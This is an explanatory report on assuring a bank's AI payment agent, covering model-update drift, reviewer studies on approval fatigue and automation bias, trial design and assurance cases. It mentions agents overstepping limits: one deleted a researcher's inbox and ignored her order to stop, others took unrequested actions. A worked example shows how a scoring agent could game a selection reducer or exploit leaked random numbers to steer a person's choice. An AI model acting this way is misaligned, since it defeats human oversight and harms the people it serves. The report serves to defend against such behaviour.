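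Even a dated model version may not guarantee the same behaviour. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 to judge the work of an agent that adapts to feedback. In May 2026, the judge's preferences strongly influenced the agent in all eight runs. In June, the same procedure showed no influence in any of eight runs. The paper attributes the change to a silent model update.

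The difference between the May and June runs is too large to be run-to-run chance, but the sixteen runs do not establish its cause, because anything else that changed between the two months could also explain it. Eight runs per month show each month's behaviour quite clearly, but the study has only two observations, one per month, of what changes between months.

In a small manual check, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that newer models could fail tasks that older ones had completed. Several newer Claude models handled structured data worse than an older version. One model also wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. This might indicate a hidden change, but ordinary run-to-run variation could explain a single failure just as well.

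To measure the effect of an update, a bank can run the old and new versions on the same requests. *RADE* (2026) proposes a statistic for the share of outcomes that change:

D = P(g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x))

For each request x, g is the type of outcome, such as answer, refuse or ask a person. A change may be an improvement, so D only identifies cases that need inspection, which the failure rate alone could miss. If an update corrects 20 errors in 1,000 requests and introduces 20 new ones, the failure rate stays the same, but D is 4%.

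The bank also needs to know how often one version gives different results when it repeats the same case. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which repeat runs of the same version differed in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. If the invoice agent had a similar rate, a D of 4% after an update could be ordinary variation.

D has a serious gap for payments. If the old version pays the right account and the new one pays a thief, both outcomes count as "pay", so a bank also has to check the amount and account. *RADE* recommends both a permanent set of test cases, which shows whether old abilities have deteriorated, and a fresh set. The fresh cases matter because developers may gradually adjust the agent to the permanent ones.

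### Which changes void earlier evidence?

Hsu and colleagues attach evidence to a precisely described deployment. The description includes the model version, the surrounding software, the tools, the credentials, the operating environment, the responsible owner and the date. Changes that ordinarily void the evidence include a new area of use, more consequential actions, the removal of a critical control, new ways for agents to delegate tasks, and a change of model or software that could alter the tested behaviour. Other changes may require only a partial retest. Applied to the invoice agent, this might mean:

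| Change | Evidence that no longer applies | Evidence that may still apply |
|---|---|---|
| New language model or instructions | Error rates, consistency and attack success rates | Proofs and tests of an unchanged enforcement point |
| New tool or broader permissions | Attack results, and error rates for tasks that could involve the tool | Tests of payment rules that the change does not affect |
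| New country, supplier group or invoice format | Error rates measured on the old mix of invoices | Proof that large payments require approval |
| Weaker or missing control | Every result obtained with the control active | Tests of the language model alone |
| Connection to another agent | Results that assumed the agents were isolated | Tests of individual components |

The last column depends on how well the bank can separate the parts. If the enforcement point relies on a risk score from the language model, replacing the model may change which payments the enforcement point allows, even though its code stays the same.

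Old results may still support a claim about a new version. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that use safe operation before a change as part of the evidence for the changed system. Some assume that the change is an improvement. That may be reasonable for a small correction to ordinary software, but an update to a language model can improve performance on most tasks and worsen it on a few, so the bank would need test results to justify the assumption.

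If a supplier replaces the model every month, the bank may not have time for 2,995 independent runs after each update. It could make a weaker claim, such as fewer than 1 failure in 100, which needs 299 runs without a failure. It could then limit the size of payments until it has more evidence, and rely more on controls that do not depend on the model. To detect changes that the supplier does not announce, the bank can run a fixed set of test invoices every day, though a small set will detect only large changes. Hsu and colleagues suggest having the evidence expire automatically after a set number of days unless someone reaffirms it or tests the agent again.

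## Do the human controls work when tested on people?

Santander's prototype ends by showing a person a list of options. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz assume that the options and reasons influence this person, who still "remains sovereign" and makes the final choice. The presentation gate is meant to protect that choice by requiring arguments on both sides and shuffling the order. The researchers ran no tests with people, so their results cannot show whether the gate works.

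Both rules leave gaps. Five strong arguments for an option and one weak objection would pass. Random ordering spreads the advantage of being listed first among the options over many decisions, but a person who chooses fraud-detection software once still sees one product first. The framing attack's 30% success rate does not show whether people changed their choices, because it counts only biased presentations.

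For an agent that proposes payments, a risk committee would want to know whether reviewers can spot a bad proposal, whether the way it is framed sways them, whether they keep performing well when the work is heavy and repetitive, and whether they can stop the agent in time. Automation bias (relying too much on a machine's output) and approval fatigue (getting so many requests that one stops reading them) could affect all of these.

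### Can reviewers detect a bad proposal?

People who check every action can stop many of an agent's excess actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, for example by reading bank transactions or buying travel insurance. Participants who had to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the excess actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones. All seven excess actions would have gone ahead without an approval step, so the average participant stopped about four.

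Approval depended heavily on how helpful an action looked. In this group, 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling, but 88% approved a phone call to the airport that nobody had asked for. Paying a doctored invoice from a familiar supplier would probably look helpful, as the phone call did.

A much larger experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), had a far worse result. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask the user before it runs a command. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Auto mode, an automated check that uses a language model, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

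Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers rejected. The sample is large, though, and the commands were not subtle.

The two experiments had different participants and tasks, so the 59.6% and 13.6% figures are only loosely comparable. The difference in how often bad proposals appeared probably contributed to the gap. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were excessive, while each of Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a session. Payment approvals at a bank are probably closer to Anthropic's test.

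The testers would also have added little to the automated check, according to Anthropic's figures. People caught six (5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode let through and 137 (15%) of the 937 that it blocked. Together, the two would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. If human and machine errors had been independent, people would have caught about 16 of the 116. A bank that multiplies the failure rates of its software and its reviewers may therefore overestimate the combined protection.

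### Where checking goes wrong

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how people miss faults even though they check. They gave 36 programmers six short tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

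In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not.

The researchers had usable results for 71 attempts at tasks with silent defects:

| Stage | Attempts |
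|---|---|
| Participant made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| The check concerned a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| It produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28 of 71 (39%). Most of the missed defects were lost between the first two stages, where participants checked something that could not have revealed the fault. One participant said of the automatic checks, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". This kind of automation bias still leaves plenty of activity in the log, so an auditor who counts clicks or comments could not distinguish it from careful review.

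Asking reviewers how sure they are is no better. Participants who missed a defect rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of 43 cases. Time spent was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Skill also mattered, although the groups were small. The seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects, and the six beginners resolved 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

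In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI system. The professionals followed the recommendations in 55% of cases. Effective reviewers would have followed the biased system less often than the fair one, but the study found no difference.

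An earlier summary from the EU Policy Lab (2024), which belongs to the same research centre, describes the overseers as largely ignoring the advice. This is compatible with the 55% figure if each decision was a choice between two candidates, because people who ignored the advice completely would still agree with it about half the time. The professionals may mostly have followed their own views, in which case the experiment is weaker evidence of automation bias than the 55% suggests, though it is still evidence that people did not filter out biased advice. The EU Policy Lab (2025) adds that the fair system reduced gender bias but did not remove the influence of the professionals' own prejudices. Improving the recommendations therefore reduced gender bias when human oversight had not.

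Results across many fields are also mixed. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. Across 370 results from 106 experiments, the combinations did significantly worse on average, according to an announcement from MIT Sloan (2024), the business school where Malone teaches. MIT Sloan also reports that combinations often fell short on decisions, did better on creative work, and were more promising where people outperformed the AI alone.

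This benchmark is stricter than a payment control needs to meet. A reviewer who can only reject proposals cannot add harmful payments, so any correct rejection is a gain over having no reviewer. But the reviewer can block legitimate payments and take up time, and the bank may relax its other controls because a person is supposed to be watching. If software alone would catch more fraud than the reviewer does, the meta-analysis is a reason to let the software block payments directly instead of only advising.

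### Does framing change what reviewers approve?

Yan's experiment suggests that context may affect what people approve. Before the simulated day began, participants said whether they would want an assistant to take certain actions automatically, ask first, or never take them. One group later received requests for 56 excess actions that they had marked "never", and approved 24. The experiment did not randomly vary the wording, so the cause may have been the concrete situation, the neutral description on the screen or inconsistency. Still, a bank should not assume that staff who endorse a principle in training will follow it when they are busy and a request seems plausible.

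*How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Anthropic's automated check reads the user's messages and the proposed commands but none of the agent's prose, because the agent might persuade the check to approve a command. The check also performed worse on a set of unauthorised actions when it received the agent's messages and tool output. Santander's design, by contrast, shows its human reader reasons written by the agent whose influence the architecture limits. It would be easy to test whether people choose better without those reasons, or with reasons from another source.

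*AI Watchdog* (2026), which presents a warning system for manipulative chatbot messages, offers useful measures for testing human controls. Its preregistered experiment with five groups measures how often participants flag a manipulative message separately from how often they choose the option the message favours. The distinction matters because a person may recognise a sales tactic and still buy the product.

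To test the presentation gate, researchers could show people three comparable products and pick one at random as the target. One group would see equally strong arguments for and against each product. Another would see five arguments for the target and one against it, which the gate also permits. The effect of framing is the difference in how often the two groups choose the target. If a third of the first group choose it, detecting a rise of ten percentage points in the second would take about 370 people per group, by the formula in the previous section. Santander's fifteen tasks, which involved no readers, could not have revealed an effect of this size.

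### What happens under load and repetition?

In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is some of the most direct evidence of approval fatigue with agents, though it compares different moments in sessions and does not establish whether tiredness, habit or growing trust caused the decline.

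Everyday use of Claude Code fits the pattern. Users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. A high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness, since users would be reviewing perfectly if 3% of commands were bad and they rejected exactly those. But 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Plans may contain more to object to, or people may read a plan more carefully than one more technical command after many others.

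Many of those commands are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents that work with users' files and finds that the human approval step contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not reveal what would happen. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script. An invoice screen that shows "Transfer €4,200 to Miller Ltd" without the account number has the same fault.

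An obvious remedy is to ask less often, and Yan tested two ways of doing so:

| | Person approves every action | Model allows some actions and asks about the rest | Person sets standing rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

When a model screened the actions first, participants still saw all seven excess actions. They spent about 12 seconds on each request instead of 8, but blocked no more of the excess actions. Standing rules did worse because participants chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. Yan cannot explain why they approved so many. Participants in all three groups still felt equally in control. The experiment lasted about eleven minutes, so it could not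 show whether fewer requests would help over a working week.

Yan added participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment ended, but the result was similar among the participants who were originally assigned at random. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion using simulated approvers whose fatigue follows assumed rules. In that simulation, reducing the number of requests helped only if the remaining ones were those that mattered.

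Reminders may briefly restore attention. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a faultless task came in between. Those 11 results came from six people, so the pattern needs testing in a larger trial. Participants also improved from fixing 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round to 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. They checked about as often, but their checks tended to be better aimed. Practice may account for part of the gain, but feedback on real misses is cheap enough for a bank to try.

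### Can reviewers stop the agent in time?

None of these experiments measured this. In the best-known example, which Yan describes, a safety researcher had instructed an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was text for the model to interpret, and no external control enforced it.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) uses a "watch mode" in which people observe an agent on deceptive web pages and can veto its actions. A similar set-up could test whether people can stop an agent within a time limit, which has to cover noticing the problem, deciding to act and waiting for the stop command to take effect.

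Suppose the invoice agent makes one payment below €1,000 every 20 seconds, without prior approval. An employee notices after five minutes that the payments look wrong, and takes another minute to stop the agent. By then the agent has made 18 payments, worth up to €18,000. If the bank instead held every payment for ten minutes before releasing it, the employee could cancel all 18. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires, among other things, that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stop them. How much that ability helps here depends on the bank's hold and on how long employees take to notice a problem, which only a drill with real staff can measure.

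### Designing a validation trial

A trial for the invoice agent could run as follows:

1. Recruit the finance staff who will approve payments, with the training they would normally receive. Online volunteers and the agent's developers have different skills and different reasons to pay attention.
2. Give them a realistic workload, such as 40 approvals a day alongside their other duties and deadlines.
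3. Plant faults at a low rate, for example one in 50 proposals. They should vary in kind and difficulty, from a changed account number to a duplicate invoice with a new date. Software intercepts every planted payment after approval, so no money moves. Staff know that tests will occur but not when, and the company promises not to discipline anyone for a miss.
4. Assign the interface at random. Half the staff might see the agent's summary and reasons, while the other half see the original invoice and the supplier's payment history and must state what they checked before the agent's reasons appear.
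5. Record how many planted faults each group rejects, and how many legitimate payments.
6. Continue for four weeks, then return after another two months without warning, because a new screen may attract attention that later fades.
7. Run stopping drills in which the agent begins a series of visibly wrong test payments, and time the response.

The bank also has to set the acceptable detection rate before the trial begins. Someone outside the team that built the agent should design the faults, since the builders would tend to plant faults that their screen reveals.

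False alarms are essential because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every fault. Psychologists combine the two rates in a measure of discrimination called d′:

d′ = z(share of faults rejected) − z(share of legitimate payments rejected)

The function z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. If staff with the old screen reject 60% of faults and 2% of legitimate payments, d′ is 0.25 + 2.05 = 2.30. If staff with the new screen reject 75% and 10%, it is 0.67 + 1.28 = 1.95. Staff with the new screen catch more faults because they are more suspicious of all payments, but they are worse at telling good payments from bad ones.

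When fraud is rare, even a 2% false-alarm rate makes most rejections wrong. If one proposal in 500 is harmful, 1,000 proposals contain two harmful ones, and reviewers reject 1.2 of them on average. They also reject about 20 legitimate payments, so only one rejection in 18 is correct. Colleagues waiting for suppliers to be paid will soon complain, and the trial has to last long enough to show whether reviewers give in to that pressure.

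The smaller the improvement the bank hopes to detect, the more reviewers it needs. With 40 approvals a day for 20 working days and one planted fault in every 50 approvals, each reviewer sees 16 faults. Distinguishing a detection rate of 60% from 75% would take about 149 faults per interface if the results were independent, but results from the same reviewer tend to be similar. With an assumed correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.2 = 4, so each interface needs about 596 faults and 38 reviewers. Detecting a rise from 60% to 85% would need only 12 reviewers per interface. A company with few reviewers could run a shared trial with other companies, or have each reviewer use both interfaces in random order.

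One fault in 50 is probably still far more than staff meet in practice, and the higher rate may keep them alert. But at one in 500, each person would meet fewer than two faults in four weeks. A compromise is to vary the rate between groups and see whether detection falls as faults become rarer.

### How medical-device makers test their users

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has asked for comparable evidence for years. Its 2016 guidance on human factors describes how manufacturers should show that people can use a device, such as an infusion pump, without serious errors. The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers generally follow it when they seek approval for devices where a mistake could cause serious harm.

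| | FDA human-factors validation | Trial of payment reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | At least 15 from each distinct group of users | Enough to estimate a detection rate, perhaps dozens |
| What they use | The final design, with its real instructions and training | The final screen, rules and training |
| Setting | Realistic simulation, or actual use where necessary | Normal work with planted faults |
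| Focus | Critical tasks, where an error could cause serious harm | Rejecting harmful proposals and stopping the agent |
| Analysis | Every error and near miss on a critical task, with its cause | Detection and false-alarm rates, plus causes of misses |
| Pass mark | None; the manufacturer must justify the remaining risk | The bank sets one in advance |
| Timing | A gap between training and test, so that some forgetting occurs | Weeks of use and a later follow-up |

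The FDA's minimum of 15 participants is suited to finding design problems. If a confusing screen would cause one user in five to make an error, the chance that at least one of 15 participants makes it is 1 − 0.8^15, or 96%. But if all 15 succeed, the true error rate could still be as high as 18%, so a test of this size cannot show that reviewers catch 95% of frauds. A single session also doesn't measure how well reviewers perform by their two-hundredth approval of the week.

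The two methods complement each other. A bank could first watch 15 employees use the approval screen, ask each one why they missed anything they did, and correct the screen. The longer trial would then measure a design free of obvious faults. The FDA's attention to causes is also worth copying, because an employee who never saw the account number needs a different remedy from one who saw it and trusted the agent.

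### Ten harmful proposals a day

Suppose an agent produces ten harmful proposals a day. The gate sends eight to reviewers and lets two through unnoticed. The reviewers reject 60% of the eight, or 4.8, so 3.2 of those plus the two unnoticed ones go ahead, 5.2 in all. With H harmful proposals, a share e that the gate escalates and a share r that reviewers reject, the number that go through is:

H × (1 − e × r)

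| Change | Calculation | Harmful proposals that go through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.6) | 5.2 |
| Gate escalates nine | 10 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.6) | 4.6 |
| Reviewers reject 70% | 10 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.7) | 4.4 |
| Gate escalates all ten | 10 × (1 − 1.0 × 0.6) | 4.0 |
| Gate blocks four of the eight itself | 2 + 4 × 0.4 | 3.6 |
| A second, independent reviewer | 10 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.84) | 3.3 |
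| Reviewers reject every harmful proposal they see | 10 × (1 − 0.8 × 1.0) | 2.0 |

Improving the reviewers by ten percentage points prevents 0.8 harmful actions, while the same improvement to the gate prevents 0.6, because the reviewers are the weaker of the two. Perfect reviewers would also prevent more harmful actions than a perfect gate, but at least two would still occur because training can't help reviewers catch proposals they don't see.

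The experiments suggest that reviewers would catch fewer than 60% of rare faults. At the 13.6% rate that Anthropic measured, 8.9 of the ten would go through, and at the 5% it measured after 50 requests, 9.6 would. The most dependable improvement in the table is probably to have the gate itself block clear cases, such as an account number that does not match the supplier's record. If it could do that for all eight, only two would go through, the same result as with perfect reviewers. However, some legitimate payments would be stopped until somebody corrected the record.

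The second reviewer's figure is the least reliable, because it assumes that two people make unrelated mistakes. In Anthropic's experiment, people were about a third as successful on commands the software had missed as on the others. If a second reviewer likewise caught only 20% of what the first missed, the pair would reject 68%, and 4.6 harmful proposals would go through instead of 3.3.

Changing the gate can also affect how well the reviewers perform. To escalate nine harmful proposals instead of eight, the gate may have to send reviewers many more harmless ones. If the extra work lowered their rejection rate from 60% to 50%, 5.5 harmful proposals would go through, more than before the change. Fewer would go through only if the reviewers still rejected more than 53%, so the bank would have to measure their rate again at the new volume.

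## How is the evidence joined, and who checks it?

A bank that has done all this work has a proof about part of its software, a report from attackers, a table of failure rates and the results of a trial of its reviewers. Its risk committee still has to decide what claims this evidence supports when taken together. An assurance case sets out the reasoning from the evidence to each claim in enough detail for an outsider to challenge it.

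### The parts of an assurance case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to advanced AI. A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim concerns safety. The writer divides this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a test result, a proof or an inspection to support it directly. At every division, the writer must explain why the larger claim has to be true if all the smaller ones are.

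The method calls a specific doubt about a claim a defeater. For example, "the old batch-payment interface may bypass the enforcement point" is a defeater for the claim that no unapproved transfer leaves the account. If investigation shows the doubt is unfounded, the writer records why. If the doubt is correct, the bank has to change the system or the argument. The bank may also accept a doubt it cannot remove, after assessing the risk. Until one of these happens, the affected claim and every claim above it count as unsupported, however good the rest of the evidence is.

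Barrett and colleagues advise teams to first address doubts about the reasoning itself, then those that would force the largest changes. A redesign can make months of detailed testing useless, so it is better to find out early that one is needed.

### A claim about selection

Suppose Santander wanted to claim that the scoring agent cannot cause its preferred option to be surfaced (shown to the person) with a probability above 60%. The claim covers tasks where the system shows three of at least ten eligible options. With ten options, a fair draw would show each one 30% of the time, so the claim allows the agent to double its preferred option's chances.

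The design that de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz published does not seem to support this claim. The agent could give its favourite candidate 0.9 on every scale and every other candidate 0.8. This spread is too small to trigger the limit on score variation, and every candidate passes the 0.3 minimum. But the Pareto step removes all the other candidates because the favourite scores higher on every scale. The favourite is then the only candidate in the lottery, so it is certain to be chosen.

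The paper does not report such an attack, and the software may contain a safeguard that the paper omits. However, the baseline selection risk index of 0.814 is the highest appearance rate minus a positive number, so the most frequently shown candidate must have appeared more than 81% of the time on average. The small candidate pool may explain this, but the result is still poor support for a 60% limit.

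One possible repair is a weighted coin toss that the agent cannot influence. In 60% of runs, the reducer ignores the scores and draws three of the ten eligible candidates at random. In the other 40%, it uses the scores as before, and the agent may be able to guarantee its favourite a place. The highest possible probability is then:

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3/10 = 0.58

With this repair, the person loses the benefit of the agent's judgement in most runs. Scores from an independent source might give better options, but the bank would then need evidence about that source. The random draw is easier to analyse, so the rest of the example uses it.

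### What each kind of evidence adds

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | No choice of scores can raise the probability above 58% in the model | Whether the model's assumptions are true and the code matches it |
| Adversarial tests | Skilled testers could not break those assumptions | Attackers with more time, skill or access |
| Run data | The software's measured rate is consistent with the limit | Conditions that the runs did not include |
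| User trial | How often people choose the favourite once they see it | How often the software shows it |

The upper limit in the proof depends on how many eligible candidates there are and whether they are different. With only four, the same formula gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 3/4 = 0.85. If a pool of ten contains three versions of one product and the agent wants the person to see any of them, a random draw includes at least one about 71% of the time, which raises the limit to about 0.83. The proof cannot establish whether two products are really different, so somebody has to inspect the pool.

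Adversarial testers should therefore spend most of their time testing the assumptions and little of it checking the arithmetic. They could try to add near-copies to the pool, remove rivals, bypass the reducer, or learn the random numbers in advance. If they failed, that would be evidence only that the assumptions hold against attackers with similar skill and access.

Run data can reveal a mismatch between the model and the code. Suppose the favourite appears in 1,130 of 2,000 independent runs under attack, or 56.5%. The 95% interval, 54.3% to 58.7%, is below the limit. But the limit applies to every task, so the bank would also have to report results by task and by number of eligible candidates.

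The user trial supports a different claim, which the committee may care about more. Suppose people choose the agent's favourite 45% of the time when its two rivals are drawn at random, and 80% of the time when the agent has arranged for both to be weak. The favourite then wins 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.8, or about 40%, of decisions. If all ten candidates were equally good and the agent had no influence, the favourite would win 10%. An agent that stays within the 60% limit on what people see could therefore quadruple its favourite's chance of being chosen.

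### How one leak defeats several branches

The proof, the attack tests and the run data all depend on the agent not knowing the random numbers before it scores the candidates. The assurance case takes this assumption from Santander's threat model.

Even after the repair, an agent with leaked random numbers can bias the result by stopping runs, although the scores have no effect on 60% of the draws. The presentation gate blocks the output if any option has no argument against it, so the agent can stop a run by leaving one out. If the software then repeats the run with new random numbers, and the agent has those in advance too, it can block each draw that doesn't select its favourite. With one repeat, the favourite's chance rises from 58% to 1 − 0.42², or 82%. With two repeats, it is 93%. The circuit breaker may not act in time, since its baseline setting appears to tolerate one anomaly.

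Without the leak, the agent could still block runs but would have no basis for choosing which ones. The proof was therefore correct for an agent without access to the numbers. The testers may have failed only because nobody gave them the numbers, and the run data describe a system without a leak. The trial still shows how people choose from a given set of options, but the bank can no longer combine it with the 58% figure.

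*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard way to write down such doubts, with fields for the rationale, the underlying assumption and the severity. An entry for the leak might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Doubt | The scoring agent may learn the random numbers before it scores |
| Rationale | The commitment shows that the numbers did not change, but not that they stayed secret |
| Underlying assumption | The randomness service and its staff disclose nothing early |
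| Severity | One repeated run raises the upper limit from 58% to 82% and undermines the proof, the attack tests and the run data |
| Possible remedy | Combine numbers from two unrelated services, and require a person's approval before any repeat |

*Defeater Cards* also asks writers to explain why they dismissed a doubt. Otherwise a team could fill its case with weak doubts, reject them all and appear rigorous. A reviewer can check whether any doubt led to a change, since a team that raised forty and changed nothing may have avoided the difficult ones.

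### Why the confidence figures cannot simply be multiplied

The 60% limit is part of the claim, and the committee's confidence that the claim is true is a separate probability. Some methods calculate that probability by combining the confidence in each part of the argument.

Barrett and colleagues tried two such methods on a seven-component fragment of a safety case, using illustrative confidence values between 60% and 90%. Multiplying the values gave about 17%. Adding up the doubts and subtracting the total from 100% gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero. For the fragment to reach 95%, every component would need about 99.3%.

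These methods can penalise careful work, because each added claim with any doubt lowers the total. A vague case with three claims may score better than a thorough one with thirty. Assurance 2.0 allows manual corrections for this, but Barrett and colleagues note that these are subjective and make results harder to reproduce.

Multiplication also requires the doubts to be independent. Adding them does not, although Barrett and colleagues describe both methods as assuming independence. The claims in their own example may share a budget, a team and information. A shared assumption can make the product too low or too high:

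| How the branches are related | Simple multiplication | With the shared assumption counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Three branches must all hold. Each has 95% confidence, and 4 of the 5 points of doubt come from one shared assumption | 85.7% | 93.0% |
| Three branches must all hold. Each has 99% confidence if the shared assumption is true, and the assumption is 80% likely | 97.0% | 77.6% |
| Either of two branches is enough. Each has 95% confidence, and 4 of the 5 points of doubt come from one shared assumption | 99.75% | 96.0% |

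The multiplication in the top row counts the same doubt three times. Bensalem and colleagues similarly point out that when layers of control must all work, but share a language model and tend to fail together, treating them as independent overstates the chance that at least one fails.

The middle row is probably the more common mistake. The engineers behind each branch assume the random numbers are secret and report 99%, so nobody includes the doubt about secrecy. In the bottom row, the bank treats two pieces of evidence as backups for each other, although one leak would defeat both. The remaining doubt is about 4%, sixteen times the 0.25% that multiplication gives.

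The bank can avoid these errors by giving the shared assumption its own branch and evidence. It would still struggle to justify a figure such as 80% for the honesty of a supplier's staff. According to Barrett and colleagues, the developers of Assurance 2.0 recommend such calculations mainly for less critical systems. A list of unresolved doubts may help a committee more than a single percentage.

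### What an execution record proves

Part of the evidence comes from the system's own records. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) defines a signed record that another program can check after an agent has acted. A record is valid if an approved contract authorised the work, that contract permitted each consequential action, refused actions had no recorded effect, nobody altered the history, and the stored inputs match the declared ones. Rhodes and Kang work for AlphaBitCore, the company that built the prototype.

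Rhodes and Kang prove that anyone who produces a valid but misleading record must have forged a signature, found two different inputs with the same digital fingerprint, or exploited a failure in the deployment. Good cryptography makes the first two extremely unlikely. What remains is:

probability of a misleading record ≤ a negligible amount + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃

Here ε₁ is the probability that an action goes unrecorded, ε₂ that the agent used an undeclared input, and ε₃ that the recorder's clock ran out of order. The paper gives no values for them. If one payment in a hundred can go through an unrecorded route, ε₁ alone is 1%, however strong the signatures are.

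The prototype reduces ε₁ by giving only one component the credentials to make changes. That component must obtain a sealed receipt from the recorder before it acts. A leaked service account would again allow changes without a receipt, so an auditor would need to inspect the credentials as well as the records.

The software rejected every manipulated record in 10,000 trials of each kind of attack tested. Rhodes and Kang caution that the design guarantees this result, so the trials confirm that the mechanism works but do not measure its security. The checks added about 2.7 milliseconds per task. The gateway that authorises actions also signs the final certificate with its own key, so anyone who stole that key could approve an action and then certify it. The proof assumes that the key is safe, but using a separate key for the certificate would remove this shared point of failure.

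For the selection claim, such records could show that the scores arrived before the random numbers and that the person saw the options the reducer chose, but not that 60% was a sensible limit. Rhodes and Kang state that their check does not assess whether the contract "was well chosen". The signed receipts that Kaul and colleagues propose have the same limitation.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes an agent at a Vietnamese bank that checked new customers against a United Nations sanctions list during a trial. It processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches because a rule for converting names dropped the accents from Vietnamese letters. A perfect execution record would have shown that the agent followed the approved rule every time, but testing the rule on names with known correct answers could show that the rule itself was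 wrong.

### What a trust certificate adds

Tuan and Sanyal propose a Trust Certificate to record such tests before deployment. It contains the agent's permitted actions and rules, the test scenarios, the results, a verdict, the date and a signature tied to one version of the agent. A change to the code, the language model or the underlying set of rules invalidates it. The verdict depends on the share of scenarios the agent passes:

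- Approved: at least 95%
- Conditional: at least 80% but below 95%, with a person's approval required before deployment
- Rejected: below 80%

Each test set in the pilot had 30 scenarios. An agent that failed one would score 96.7% and receive approval, even if the failed scenario involved payments to a sanctioned company. A safer rule would reject any agent that failed a critical scenario, whatever its overall score.

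The certificate also depends on which rules the tests cover. Tuan and Sanyal require tests for at least 95% of the applicable regulations, but their proposed method, which generates scenarios from a structured description of an industry's rules, covered 48.3% of 125 requirements, or about 60. Its tests detected an average of 40% of the 25 faults they planted in agents. The best of the four methods detected 57%, but the differences between methods could have been due to chance. A certificate based on such tests could therefore miss many known faults.

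No agent in the pilot met the 95% pass threshold, and Tuan and Sanyal describe the verdict thresholds as illustrative. They disclose that one author founded the company behind the platform and designed both the set of rules and the checklist used to assess coverage. In the main experiment, the same language model wrote the scenarios and judged them. The signature would prove who issued the certificate and that nobody had changed it, but it would not make the assessment independent.

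### Who checks the case?

The bank's own validators have the best access. They can inspect code, repeat tests after each update and question the agent's builders. But they may share the builders' assumptions, and under the OCC's assurance pillar theirs may be the only review before an examiner's. Barrett and colleagues recommend an internal challenger to look constantly for weaknesses, and outside testers to attack the safety case itself.

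In accredited certification, an outside body audits an organisation's AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to manage its AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets the requirements for that system. The certification body normally issues a certificate for three years and returns for annual checks. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies, including their auditors' competence, and a national accreditation body can then check the certifier.

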